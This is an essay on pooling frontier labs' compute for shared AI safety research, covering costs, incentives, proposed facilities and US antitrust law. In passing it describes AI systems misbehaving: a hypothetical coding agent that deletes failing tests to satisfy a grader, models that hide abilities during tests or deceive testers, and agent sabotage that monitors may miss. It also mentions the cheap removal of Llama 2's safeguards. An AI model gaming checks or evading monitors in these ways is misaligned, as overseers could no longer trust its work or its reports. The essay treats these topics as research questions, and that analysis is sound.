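# Pooling compute for AI safety research across labs: costs, incentives and the spread of safety methods

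## What pooled safety compute means

Pooled safety compute is computing power that several AI companies contribute to common research on making AI models safer. "Compute" covers the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, study and run the models. The contributors would be frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their chips are scarce. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, and the company calls the market for it "intensely competitive" in its October 2026 prospectus, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Suppose someone asks each lab to give a tenth of its chips to a shared safety facility, which would allot compute from several labs to safety research whose results apply beyond any one of them. Whether this is worthwhile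 depends on exactly what each lab contributes and how it would otherwise have used it.

There are three main positions. Supporters of a shared facility want labs to jointly fund the safety research that all of them need but none has enough reason to fund alone. Others would keep the work inside each lab and rely on companies competing on safety, which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei now also wants capability to advance more slowly. A third camp wants the law to set a minimum. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, suggests that the US government require frontier companies to spend perhaps 25 percent of their compute on safety research that they publish, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. If companies chose to donate, a legal minimum could end up supplying a shared pool.

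Few large pools exist, and the idea is still loosely defined. Felstead's (2025) antitrust paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists compute pooling among several ways for labs to cooperate and defines it as shared access to computing infrastructure for safety-related work. Felstead expects pooling to speed up safety testing, help smaller labs and protect safety work when resources run short, but leaves the structure of any agreement to later work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint safety standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*), but common standards do not require labs to share compute.

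### Three uses for the same chips

A frontier lab serves customers, which means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Engineers call this inference. The lab also does capability research, training stronger models and running the experiments behind them. And it does safety research, which tries to make models less likely to cause serious harm, or to detect when they might. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of this choice, writes the constraint in one line:

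x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute used for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for serving customers. Gan's reference case assumes shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent, but no lab reported these figures. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent would take 5 percentage points from capability research, serving customers or both.

The loss is real because nobody can store a chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) or use it twice. The opportunity cost of the safety work is what the lab could have done with the chip for customers or capability research. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic says it can shift chips between paying customers, its own staff and the building of new models, because they all belong to "a single, fungible pool". It also says demand has historically exceeded capacity. A company in that position could put nearly every chip it gives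 away to another use.

Nearly all of a lab's chips are in use, though some stand idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a mock disclosure for an imaginary lab that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent for customers, and leaves 7 percent idle. Small shares go to screening for misuse and to research with little effect on capability. The idle 7 percent would be a poor basis for a pool because it includes spare machines on standby, machines that are down and new racks that have yet to start work, and a researcher could hardly plan a three-month experiment around those.

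Safety research varies enormously in how much compute it needs. Two projects near the low end are listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page, which describes machines that the nonprofit lends to researchers. One is a lie detector for language models, which asks a model a fixed set of unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie and needs little more than a model to question. The other stripped most of the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model on a budget of a few hundred dollars, to show how easily others could do the same.

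Monitoring is among the more compute-intensive kinds of safety work. If a lab wants a second model to read everything its AI agents do and flag problems, the compute that monitor needs grows with the agents' activity. AI Futures Project gives monitoring as its example of safety work that needs a lot of compute while models are running, and says that other research agendas need it in advance, for the science. A pool suits the advance work better, because it could provide the compute to develop a monitor and test it on several labs' models, but each lab would still have to run the monitor on its own chips for as long as it uses its agents.

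### Five ways to contribute

"Pooling" can describe at least five arrangements. The table gives each in its plain form; a contract could change most of the entries.

| Arrangement | Who controls the hardware | Who sees the results | What the contributor gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for grants | Whichever provider the researcher rents from | The researcher, then everyone on publication | Cash |
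| Cloud credits | The cloud company or lab that issues them | The researcher, then everyone on publication; the issuer can see usage | Capacity it could have sold |
| Donated chip-hours on a lab's own machines | The contributing lab | The lab, potentially while the work is running; others once the researcher publishes | Chip-hours, and staff time to host outsiders |
| Jointly owned cluster | A separate body, under rules the owners agree | All members, and the public if the rules require it | Money or machines, and the power to set priorities alone |
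| Access to unreleased models | The lab that built the model | The researcher and the lab; others if the access terms allow | Some secrecy and security, staff time, few chips |

Grants are the easiest arrangement to set up. Felstead describes the AI Safety Fund, through which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include the largest labs, supports independent research. With a grant, the donor gives money and keeps all its chips, so the researcher must rent chips in the same tight market where the labs are buying.

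Credits deal with that by giving the researcher prepaid use of a particular provider's machines or models. They have tended to be small. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a 2024 survey of what labs had done for outsiders, records that Anthropic gave some researchers $1,000, or sometimes more, in credits for using its models. The face value of a credit is also a poor guide to what it costs the lab. A lab that gives away $1,000 of credits at list price loses $1,000 only if a paying customer would otherwise have used that capacity.

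Donated chip-hours and a jointly owned cluster come closest to a shared safety facility. With donated chip-hours, outside researchers use a lab's own machines, so they can work on its newest models without the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the lab. But the company whose models they are testing can watch their work, and it may want its chips back when it is busy. A jointly owned cluster avoids both problems, but it can run only the models that somebody is willing to place on it. Those might be limited to models whose weights are already public, unless the labs agree to hand over their own.

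No cluster jointly owned by frontier labs has a record to study, but smaller shared clusters give some idea of how one might be run. Harvard's Kempner Institute (2024) has written rules for its academic cluster that cover access, contributed hardware, user fees and fair shares. The Center for AI Safety's cluster has ten Oracle Cloud servers with eight chips each, according to its *CAIS Compute Cluster* documentation. An older copy of the same page listed 256 chips, compared with 80 now. The nonprofit offers the cluster free because, it says, running large models is "expensive and often cumbersome", which shuts out many researchers outside industry.

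The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* sets a hard limit of 48 hours per job on its cluster, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips, with exceptions at the staff's discretion. This is sensible for a small cluster with many users, but in a large pool the same rule would delay the big experiments that are the best reason for having one.

Access to unreleased models involves almost no hardware, yet it may determine how useful the other four are, because even ten thousand chips are little help to a researcher without a model worth studying. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which drew on interviews with AI researchers, found that insufficient access to models frequently holds research back, and that the kind of access needed varies greatly by field. One project may only need to query a model, while another needs to retrain it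 or inspect its parameters.

### Private chips and public findings

A pool uses chips, which a lab can keep to itself, to produce findings, which are mostly impossible to keep from other labs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that owners can keep others from using their chips and can easily count how many they have. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one party's use leaves no less for others. The same is true of a published safety method, and it is hard to exclude those who did not pay for it, which makes it close to a public good. Once the recipe for the lie detector is in print, a lab that contributed nothing to it can use it as fully as one that did.

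That creates room for free riding, which means benefiting from what others pay for while contributing little or nothing. Suppose there are five labs, and each contribution costs 10 and produces research worth 4 to every lab. If all five contribute, each receives research worth 20, a net gain of 10. If one lab drops out while the other four stay, it receives 16 and pays nothing, a net gain of 16. So each lab does better by leaving, even though all five are worse off if they all leave. Felstead draws on earlier work that treats the wider race to cut corners on safety as the same kind of problem.

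Additionality is the safety research that happens only because of the pool. If a lab gives 1,000 chips to the facility but moves 600 chips from its own safety team to its product teams, safety research gains only 400 chips, even though the lab will still announce a contribution of 1,000.

Safety research can also make models more capable, an effect called capability spillover. For example, a tool built to catch an AI agent's mistakes could help train the next agent to make fewer of them, which would make it a better product. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and proposes publication as the remedy. A company that used compute set aside for published safety research to do capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. This weakens the motive to disguise capability research as safety research, but it does not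 prevent spillover, and publishing the results spreads the capability gains further.

### Ten percent of what, and for how long

A pledge of "10 percent of compute" has no definite size until someone specifies what total the 10 percent is taken from and over what period. For example, a lab might have 100,000 chips when it signs and use half of them for research of all kinds. If its stock doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it will have 400,000 chips a year later.

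| Reading of "10 percent" | Chips at signing | Chips a year later | Share of all chips a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of total compute, as it grows | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10% |
| Of research compute only, as it grows | 5,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
| Of compute held on signing day, every year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| Of one year's use of signing-day compute, spread over four years | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.6% |

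After a year, the first reading delivers sixteen times as much compute as the last, yet a lab could describe any of the four as a tenth of its compute. The lower two rows are plausible. In Gan's summary, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to give safety research 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, and that wording fits either row.

The base of a percentage can also change which of two proposals is larger. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. AI Futures Project's 25 percent is a share of all compute. If research uses half of a lab's compute, and research spending is proportional to compute use, a third of the research budget comes to about 17 percent of all compute, which is less than AI Futures Project's figure.

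When a lab contributes its compute during the year also matters. A lab that must contribute a tenth of its annual chip-hours could set aside one chip in ten all year or lend all its chips for about five weeks, and researchers could run very different experiments under each arrangement. If the lab only had to meet an annual total, it could choose the weeks when its own business needed the chips least. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a breakdown every two weeks, which would make this timing visible. They also suggest converting different chips into a common unit, since a lab could otherwise contribute the oldest tenth of its chips.

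Somebody outside the lab would have to check the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports, verified by independent auditors, on how a company splits its compute among AI research, safety research and outside customers. The auditors would still need a rule for classifying work that helps both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen count any job with a positive effect on capability as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Under that rule, a lab that believed it was giving 10 percent might be giving much less.

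## The case for a shared facility

Published safety findings are close to a public good, which is the basis of the main argument for a shared facility. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may provide too little AI safety because a company pays for it out of its own profits but cannot capture all the benefits.

Suppose a finding would be worth the same amount to each of five labs. A lab that funds the research alone gets a fifth of the total value, so if it considers only its own returns, it will turn down any project whose total value is less than five times its cost. For example, it would turn down a $10 million project worth $30 million to the five labs together, because its own share would be only $6 million. If the labs split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million for something worth $6 million to it. If the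 finding also protects the public, a lab that funds it alone gets an even smaller share of the total value.

The argument is weaker for safety work that customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, points out that making a product safer is, up to a point, making it better, which can raise profits. A lab hardly needs a pool to give it a reason to stop its coding agent from deleting customers' files. It has much less reason to study whether the models of 2030 might deceive their testers, since that work won't affect sales for years and would help its competitors just as much.

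A single lab might also gain enough to pay for the whole project. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this possibility for states, some of which may have the resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. In the example above, a lab that stood to gain $15 million of the $30 million would fund the project by itself. So the case for pooling is strongest when several labs of similar size would benefit.

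The labs accept at least part of this reasoning. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, and that this work mattered more than first getting an antitrust exemption. He compared the effort with aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). But companies can cooperate like this without sharing chips, so supporters of a pool need further arguments.

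### When duplication is waste

One argument for a shared facility is that labs waste effort by working separately. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage compares AI development to a world where law or mistrust keeps builders from teaming up, so one person constructs each building without all the expertise the job needs. Brundage says the best safety research engineer currently helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most advanced models.

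Felstead also expects collaboration to avoid redundant work, but lists this as a benefit of exchanging methods and evaluation metrics, not of pooling compute. I think the difference is important because labs could stop repeating one another's experiments by publishing what they had already tried, without sharing compute. A shared facility could easily repeat an experiment that a lab had kept private. According to *On closed door AI safety research*, a forum post that draws on multiple accounts, frontier labs keep some safety research internal. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much work the labs duplicate.

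Some repetition is useful because experiments can go wrong. Suppose a test of a new monitor has a 20 percent chance of giving the wrong result. If one facility runs the test once and every lab relies on it, there is a 20 percent chance that they are all wrong. If three teams run it separately and go with the majority, that chance falls to about 10 percent, provided their errors are independent. Three teams that use the same flawed benchmark will probably get the same wrong result. Also, a method that works on one lab's model may fail on another's, so a second lab that repeats the test on its own model learns something new.

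A facility could keep much of this protection with fewer runs. If five labs each run the same ten experiments, they make 50 runs. A facility could run all ten once, then pay two more teams to each repeat the three that labs most want to rely on. That would take 16 runs and leave 34 for new work, but the other seven experiments would not be repeated.

A merged programme could also back too few ideas. Sastry and colleagues raise the counterargument that parallel bets on safety may lead to faster innovation than a single large project, and that institutions will then share some of the results. If five labs try five different approaches, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of working, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one works. A committee that put all the compute behind one approach would have to raise that approach's chances from 20 to 67 percent to do as well.

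Merging is most useful for shared tools, such as software for running safety tests. These take a lot of work to build, and users will notice if the tools break. Merging is riskier for findings that labs would rely on without checking, such as the share of sabotage attempts that a monitor catches.

### Experiments too large for outsiders

Some safety experiments need more compute than universities and nonprofits can afford. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that work that depends on frontier models and significant compute is often difficult for independent researchers. It said this when announcing a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute set up. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Safety researchers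 rarely need to train such a model from scratch, but they may need to retrain one or run thousands of copies of it.

Even a large donation of compute looks small compared with what the labs own. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia pledged compute that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British safety research. Nvidia had not yet chosen the providers or agreed terms when Dina (2026) reported the pledge in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*. The pledge averages $50 million a year, which would keep about 2,300 chips running around the clock at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Five labs with 100,000 chips each could supply 5,000 by giving up 1 percent.

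A nonprofit could also buy the chips itself. *Just Compute* proposes one that would raise billions of dollars to do this, so that good researchers could work on socially valuable AI without joining a frontier lab. Sastry and colleagues write that a public compute provider might buy enough to negotiate lower prices, if the law allowed it.

But OpenAI takes the same facts to mean that frontier labs are in a unique position to do this research, which is a reason to leave the work with them.

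### Independent results that anyone can use

A company that declares its own model safe has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Brundage, who left OpenAI partly to change his biases and incentives, wants sceptical third parties to be able to check that AI systems are safe without compromising the systems' security. Sastry and colleagues make a similar point about legitimacy. They expect it to be less of a concern for an international project, especially if the members are democratically accountable and come from all regions of the world.

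A separate name and staff would not be enough to make a facility neutral, however. If its chips came from five labs, it would depend on the companies whose models it studied. Nvidia's pledge shows how a donor's interests can enter the work. The researchers would use Nvidia's chips, through its cloud partners, and Nvidia's software for securing AI agents. If they found a serious flaw in that software, they would have to report it while relying on Nvidia for compute. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has a similar weakness because it would have no government oversight, according to The Information.

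Supporters also want the results to help developers who paid nothing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes publishing safety findings for use around the world, and Felstead expects shared methods to raise the minimum standard across the industry. A start-up that could never afford to develop a monitor might still be able to build one from published instructions, though small developers may not do so in practice.

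Safety findings are harder to publish when they would also help someone build a more capable model. A commenter on *On closed door AI safety research* thinks labs would probably not want to publish work on scalable oversight by default, for example. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or extensive for people to check directly. A reply suggests that a trusted intermediary could decide which details are safe to share. A shared facility would be well suited to this role, but its output would then be less open than its supporters tend to suggest.

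### Proposals for working together

Ho and colleagues proposed an international AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have its own compute and engineers, and would sign agreements with leading developers for access to their models. The US and UK governments, frontier labs and civil society groups would lead the effort at first, though governments would not have to run it. Membership would later broaden so that developers worldwide would recognise the project's research. Ho and colleagues also hope that its reputation and resources would attract experts who would otherwise work on something else.

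A main obstacle, according to Ho and colleagues, is that a shared project might draw safety researchers away from the labs, where they can see up close how developers build the models, and leave the labs short of expertise. They suggest dual appointments, so that a researcher could work for a lab and the project at once.

The other obstacle is access to models. An outsider with access might copy a model's weights, imitate the model by training on its outputs, or learn how to build a similar one. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to refuse access, and a leak could also spread dangerous technology. Ho and colleagues would restrict membership and limit what each researcher can see. They also note that research that needs the weights, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, may not need the newest model. They leave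 open whether a shared project would be the most effective way to make AI safer.

Brundage's "CERN for AI" is a much more ambitious proposal, in which companies and countries would eventually develop the most advanced AI together. The first of its four steps is to build highly secure chips and data centres to prevent theft. The second is safety research. Participants would test one another's models, let outside scientists study frontier models in a secure setting, and use their combined compute to run AI systems that search other AI systems for weaknesses. The last two steps are to scale AI well beyond human intelligence and distribute the benefits. Brundage argues that a single project with a clear lead could slow down when safety required it, which is hard for companies that are almost level.

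In the third step, however, Brundage expects the partners to start moving chips from automated safety research to capability research. A lab that wanted to support only safety would need an agreement that ruled this out. Europe is already planning a joint capability project, the European Future AI Lab. This public-private venture to develop frontier models has over €1 billion in initial funding and is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

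Another model is a hub that pools findings instead of chips and gives members access according to the research they contribute. Frontier labs that shared substantial original work would see the most. Smaller companies and safety nonprofits would contribute less and see less, and the public would get edited summaries. Contributors could keep a finding to themselves for 6 to 18 months before sharing it more widely. This would turn safety findings from a public good into a club good, which many members can use at once but outsiders cannot. Labs would have a stronger reason to contribute, but the hub would shut out developers with nothing to trade, the group that publication was supposed to help.

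### How one facility could work

A facility that does only safety research could combine parts of these proposals. Suppose five labs with 100,000 chips each want to set one up. Brundage suggests starting small, with one company giving 1 percent of its compute, another matching it, and the first then increasing its share to 3 percent. He also suggests an assurance contract, which binds nobody until enough parties have signed. The labs could use both ideas by agreeing that no one has to contribute until four of the five sign. Each signatory would then give 1 percent, rising to 3 percent after a year if the others had contributed as promised. If all five joined and their chip counts stayed the same, the facility would have 5,000 chips at first and 15,000 after the increase.

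Half of these chips could go into a joint cluster, and the other half could stay in the labs' own data centres for work on models that the labs will not allow off their premises. University groups, nonprofits, small developers and the labs' own researchers could all apply on one short form, stating their research question, how many chips they need and which models they want to study.

A panel of nine, including five members from outside the labs, would choose the projects. A lab could refuse to host a project that threatened its security, but it could not choose projects for its own chips. The panel would reserve a fifth of the compute for repeating important results and a tenth for ideas that most of its members had rejected. These reserves would protect some of the independent checks and parallel lines of research that a merged programme might lose.

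Suppose a university group wants to know whether a monitor trained to catch sabotage by one lab's agents also works on another lab's. The group asks for 500 chips for 30 days, or 360,000 chip-hours, which is a tenth of the facility's capacity for that month. It trains the monitor on the joint cluster, then tests it inside both labs with help from lab employees who also hold posts at the facility. The monitor misses far more sabotage at the second lab. Since both labs would want to act on this result, the panel pays a different team to repeat the test.

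The group must publish its methods, code and results within six months, even if the monitor fails. The labs get 30 days to fix any security holes before publication, but they cannot block a paper because it makes them look bad. If details would also help build more capable models, a reviewer who works for none of the labs decides what to leave out. Ho and colleagues suggest that members could own commercially valuable by-products together or license them cheaply, which would give labs something in return for their chips.

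Any developer could join by giving the same percentage as the others, so a start-up with 200 chips would contribute two. Developers that gave nothing could still apply for compute and use whatever the facility published, but they would have no say in choosing the panel and no right to the cheap licences. Brundage also asks how a collaboration that had become an ineffective bureaucracy could wind down gracefully. The simplest answer is a fixed term, with the chips going back to the labs after three years unless the members voted to continue.

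## The case for each lab running its own safety research

The simplest alternative to a shared facility is for each lab to keep its chips, do its own safety research and publish the findings. Other developers can then use those findings as freely as if they came from a joint facility. The chips should therefore go wherever they yield the most useful research, which supporters of in-house work believe is usually the lab that built the model. If a chip yields half as much useful research in a shared facility as in a lab, the facility needs twice as many chips to match the lab's output.

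Publication alone does not give a lab enough reason to pay for research that mostly benefits others. So supporters of in-house research have to show both that labs do the work better and that something else leads them to do enough of it.

### Research on models still in training

OpenAI wrote in a February 2026 statement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, that responsible development requires a significant amount of safety work "tightly integrated with model building and deployment".

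Suppose a lab is ten weeks into training a coding agent when a researcher notices that the agent deletes failing tests instead of fixing the code. The lab saves a copy of the model every week, so the researcher tests the old copies and finds that the behavior began in week six. According to the training logs, engineers installed an automatic grader that week that gives full marks whenever no test fails. The team corrects the grader, goes back to the copy from week five and resumes training. An outside facility with only the finished model could have caught the cheating, but it would have had to guess the cause and could not have rerun the training.

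OpenAI favours releasing models in steps because this reveals problems early and gives concrete evidence of what works. Much of that evidence is in customer conversations and agent logs, which a lab may be unable to share with outsiders for privacy reasons.

Outsiders may also be too slow. Suppose a lab replaces its best model every 120 days. If a shared facility needs 45 days to approve a project and arrange access, 30 days for the experiment and another 30 for a second team to repeat it, the confirmed result arrives 15 days before the lab replaces the model. A researcher inside the lab could start on the first day. Much older models are a poor substitute. Amodei writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree, and compares working on their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. A model one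 generation old is a much better substitute, though, and many results would probably carry over to the newer model.

OpenAI concedes that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, such as conceptual and theoretical work. This is limited support for pooling compute, because theorists need few chips. The experiments that need the most chips are often the ones for which access to a lab's newest models matters most. But some large experiments don't require any lab's secrets. For instance, a joint cluster would be well suited to testing one monitor on twenty models with public weights. The cluster's researchers would still have to go to the labs to work on unreleased models.

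### Keeping the newest models in one place

A joint cluster that held unreleased models would give thieves another target. Suppose each of five labs faces a 2 percent chance per year that someone steals its newest model from its own data centre. Together, the labs should expect one theft every ten years. If all five also keep copies in a joint cluster that is just as secure, the expected number of stolen models doubles, and a single break-in could expose all five. The labs could jointly pay for better security than any of them has alone, but staff from rival companies and several universities would need to work at the cluster.

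The best reply is that the weights can stay where they are. A researcher would write the experiment and send the code to the lab, which would run it on its own machines and return only the results. The lab could also limit how much data leaves those machines. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about a thousand days to copy them through that channel.

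Such limits protect the weights better than they protect ideas, because a visiting researcher could still learn how the lab trains its models. Even when OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in 2025 by running their own safety tests on each other's models, they used only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have done this because they feared regulators, but commercial secrecy would explain it just as well.

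Publishing also carries security risks, whoever does the research. A paper on the kinds of sabotage a monitor misses would help other labs fix their monitors, but it would also help anyone trying to evade them. Labs could share such findings only with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a voluntary arrangement for exchanging information, although Felstead found very few public details about how it works. A lab's lawyers might approve that kind of sharing more readily than publication. But start-ups and universities outside the group would not see the findings, which would weaken the case for in-house research because it rests partly on findings being open to all.

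### Competing on safety

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how the race to the top is meant to work. A lab publishes a new safety technique, and other companies adopt it. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors copy those practices to avoid losing recruits. The lab also publishes detailed analyses of its risks, which help the public oversee the industry.

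Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence.

This is a chief executive's account of his own company, with no figures for how many competitors changed course or how much they spent. Competition for recruits also seems to work best for things that recruits can see. They can read each lab's published safety papers, but cannot find out what share of its compute goes to safety. A lab might therefore win more recruits with one famous paper than with a large programme of dull but necessary tests. Audited reports on compute, such as those Lifland proposes, would let recruits and customers compare the share that each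 lab devotes to safety.

Competition can also discourage publication. If customers will pay more for an agent that rarely makes damaging mistakes, a lab that learns how to build one can profit by keeping the method secret. A lab has less to lose by publishing long-term research, such as work on whether future models might deceive their testers, but customers give it little reason to fund that research.

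Amodei also acknowledges that a lab has more influence over its competitors when it is ahead of them, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. But he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and now also wants laws on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development.

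### Companies studying their own products

A company's commercial interest in declaring its own model safe can affect both the results of its safety research and which questions get compute, because managers influence both. Suppose a lab plans to release a model in three weeks and has 500 chips free for safety work. One team wants to improve a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Another wants to find out whether the model hides some of its abilities during tests, and a bad result would delay the release. If the manager chooses the filter, the lab gets useful safety research and avoids the more awkward experiment.

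Jan Leike complained about this kind of pressure when he resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as Felstead recounts.

Amodei's answer was to commit Anthropic, in September 2026, to giving a team of independent evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training process. He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November the company had begun working with evaluators in this way, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

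Embedded evaluators would address several objections to in-house research. They could study a model during training without its weights leaving the lab, and they would have less reason than employees to want a particular result. But checking a lab's work is a narrower job than choosing what to research. An evaluator who suspected that a model was hiding its abilities might need 500 chips for a month to find out, and the lab would still decide whether to provide them. A shared facility could help by guaranteeing outside researchers an allotment on the lab's own machines.

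### What antitrust law forbids

A lab that studies its own models and publishes the results makes no agreement with a competitor. This is a legal advantage because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on deals between competitors, applies only to agreements. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases.

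Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", which means that they condemn them without considering the justification. Felstead identifies several ways in which labs that cooperate on safety could get into trouble:

- They might limit output, for example by agreeing not to release models above a certain capability.
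- They might fix prices, perhaps by setting a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research.
- They might divide the market, so that one lab serves hospitals and another serves banks.
- They might exchange sensitive information, such as planned prices or launch dates, that makes it easier for them to stop competing hard.

Limits on output, price fixing and market division are usually illegal per se, and good intentions are not much of a defence. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a society of engineers that banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people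 who are not their customers. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

The purpose of a joint research facility is to produce research that would not otherwise exist, and each lab remains free to decide what to build, when to release it and how much to charge. An agreement to slow down, by contrast, works only if competitors supply less than they otherwise would. A facility does take some chips away from customers, but at 1 percent of each lab's stock the effect on what they can buy would be small. At 25 percent, in a market already short of chips, a plaintiff could plausibly argue that the labs were using the facility to disguise an agreement to cut output.

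The distinction would also be less clear if the facility had power over releases. Felstead examines a proposal in which every lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and all of them pause some work when one lab's model fails a test. This arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement to pause, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. A facility that could tell its members to hold back their models would have the same problem.

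### What the research act protects

Under the US *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, a joint venture can include experiments, prototype testing, the exchange of research information and the running of facilities for such work. A shared safety facility fits that description well.

The Act gives such a venture two main protections. Courts must apply the rule of reason, so they cannot find the venture illegal per se. And if the members notify the government, plaintiffs who win can recover only their actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times their losses.

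To qualify for the limit on damages, the members must tell the Department of Justice and the FTC who they are and what they plan to do, within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The government then publishes a short general notice and keeps the rest of the filing confidential. The members must also report each change in membership within 90 days, so a facility that any start-up could join would have to file repeatedly.

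Even with these protections, the government can sue, and a court can decide that the venture does more harm than good. The Act also does not cover several kinds of agreement that labs might want to include in a contract.

| Term in the labs' contract | Position under the Act, on a plain reading |
|---|---|
| Members give chips to a joint cluster and run safety experiments on it | Protected |
| Members exchange safety research | Protected |
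| Members tell one another their costs, prices or sales | Outside the Act unless the research reasonably requires it |
| Each member promises to keep its own safety team at its present size | Outside the Act |
| No member may release a model until the facility approves it | Outside the Act, and possibly illegal per se |

The promise about safety teams is meant to stop labs from cutting their own safety research when they join, so that the pooled research adds to what they already do. But the Act does not protect most agreements that require members to take part in other research, so it may not cover this promise. A term outside the Act is not necessarily illegal, but it is subject to ordinary antitrust law, including treble damages. Each lab could instead make its own public promise, provided it did so independently.

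A smaller problem is that pooling could reveal how many chips each lab has. If every lab must contribute 1 percent of its chips, somebody has to know each lab's total, and a competitor could use that total to estimate how many customers the lab can serve. An outside auditor could collect the totals and tell each lab only how much it must contribute.

The Act's separate rules for organisations that develop voluntary standards protect those organisations but not the companies that take part in them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore have less protection in their planned standards body than as members of a joint research facility.

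### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

The antitrust debate in 2026 has mostly been about slowing AI development. In his September 12 essay, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin its safety work, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

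Three days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he did not expect to need a waiver, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they were partly talking about different things. Existing law allows labs to do a great deal of joint safety research, but an agreement on how fast to improve their models would carry much more legal risk.

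On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all US subscribers. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, largely through Amodei's essay and the public replies other AI leaders gave the same day. They say this would make subscriptions worth less. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The press had reported no ruling by early December.

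The lawsuit's claim would be harder to make against a research facility, since the plaintiffs would have to explain how safety experiments had made their subscriptions worse. But if the same companies launched a facility while they were discussing how to slow down, plaintiffs might present it as part of a wider agreement. The labs would be wise to keep separate staff and records for the facility and the slowdown discussions.

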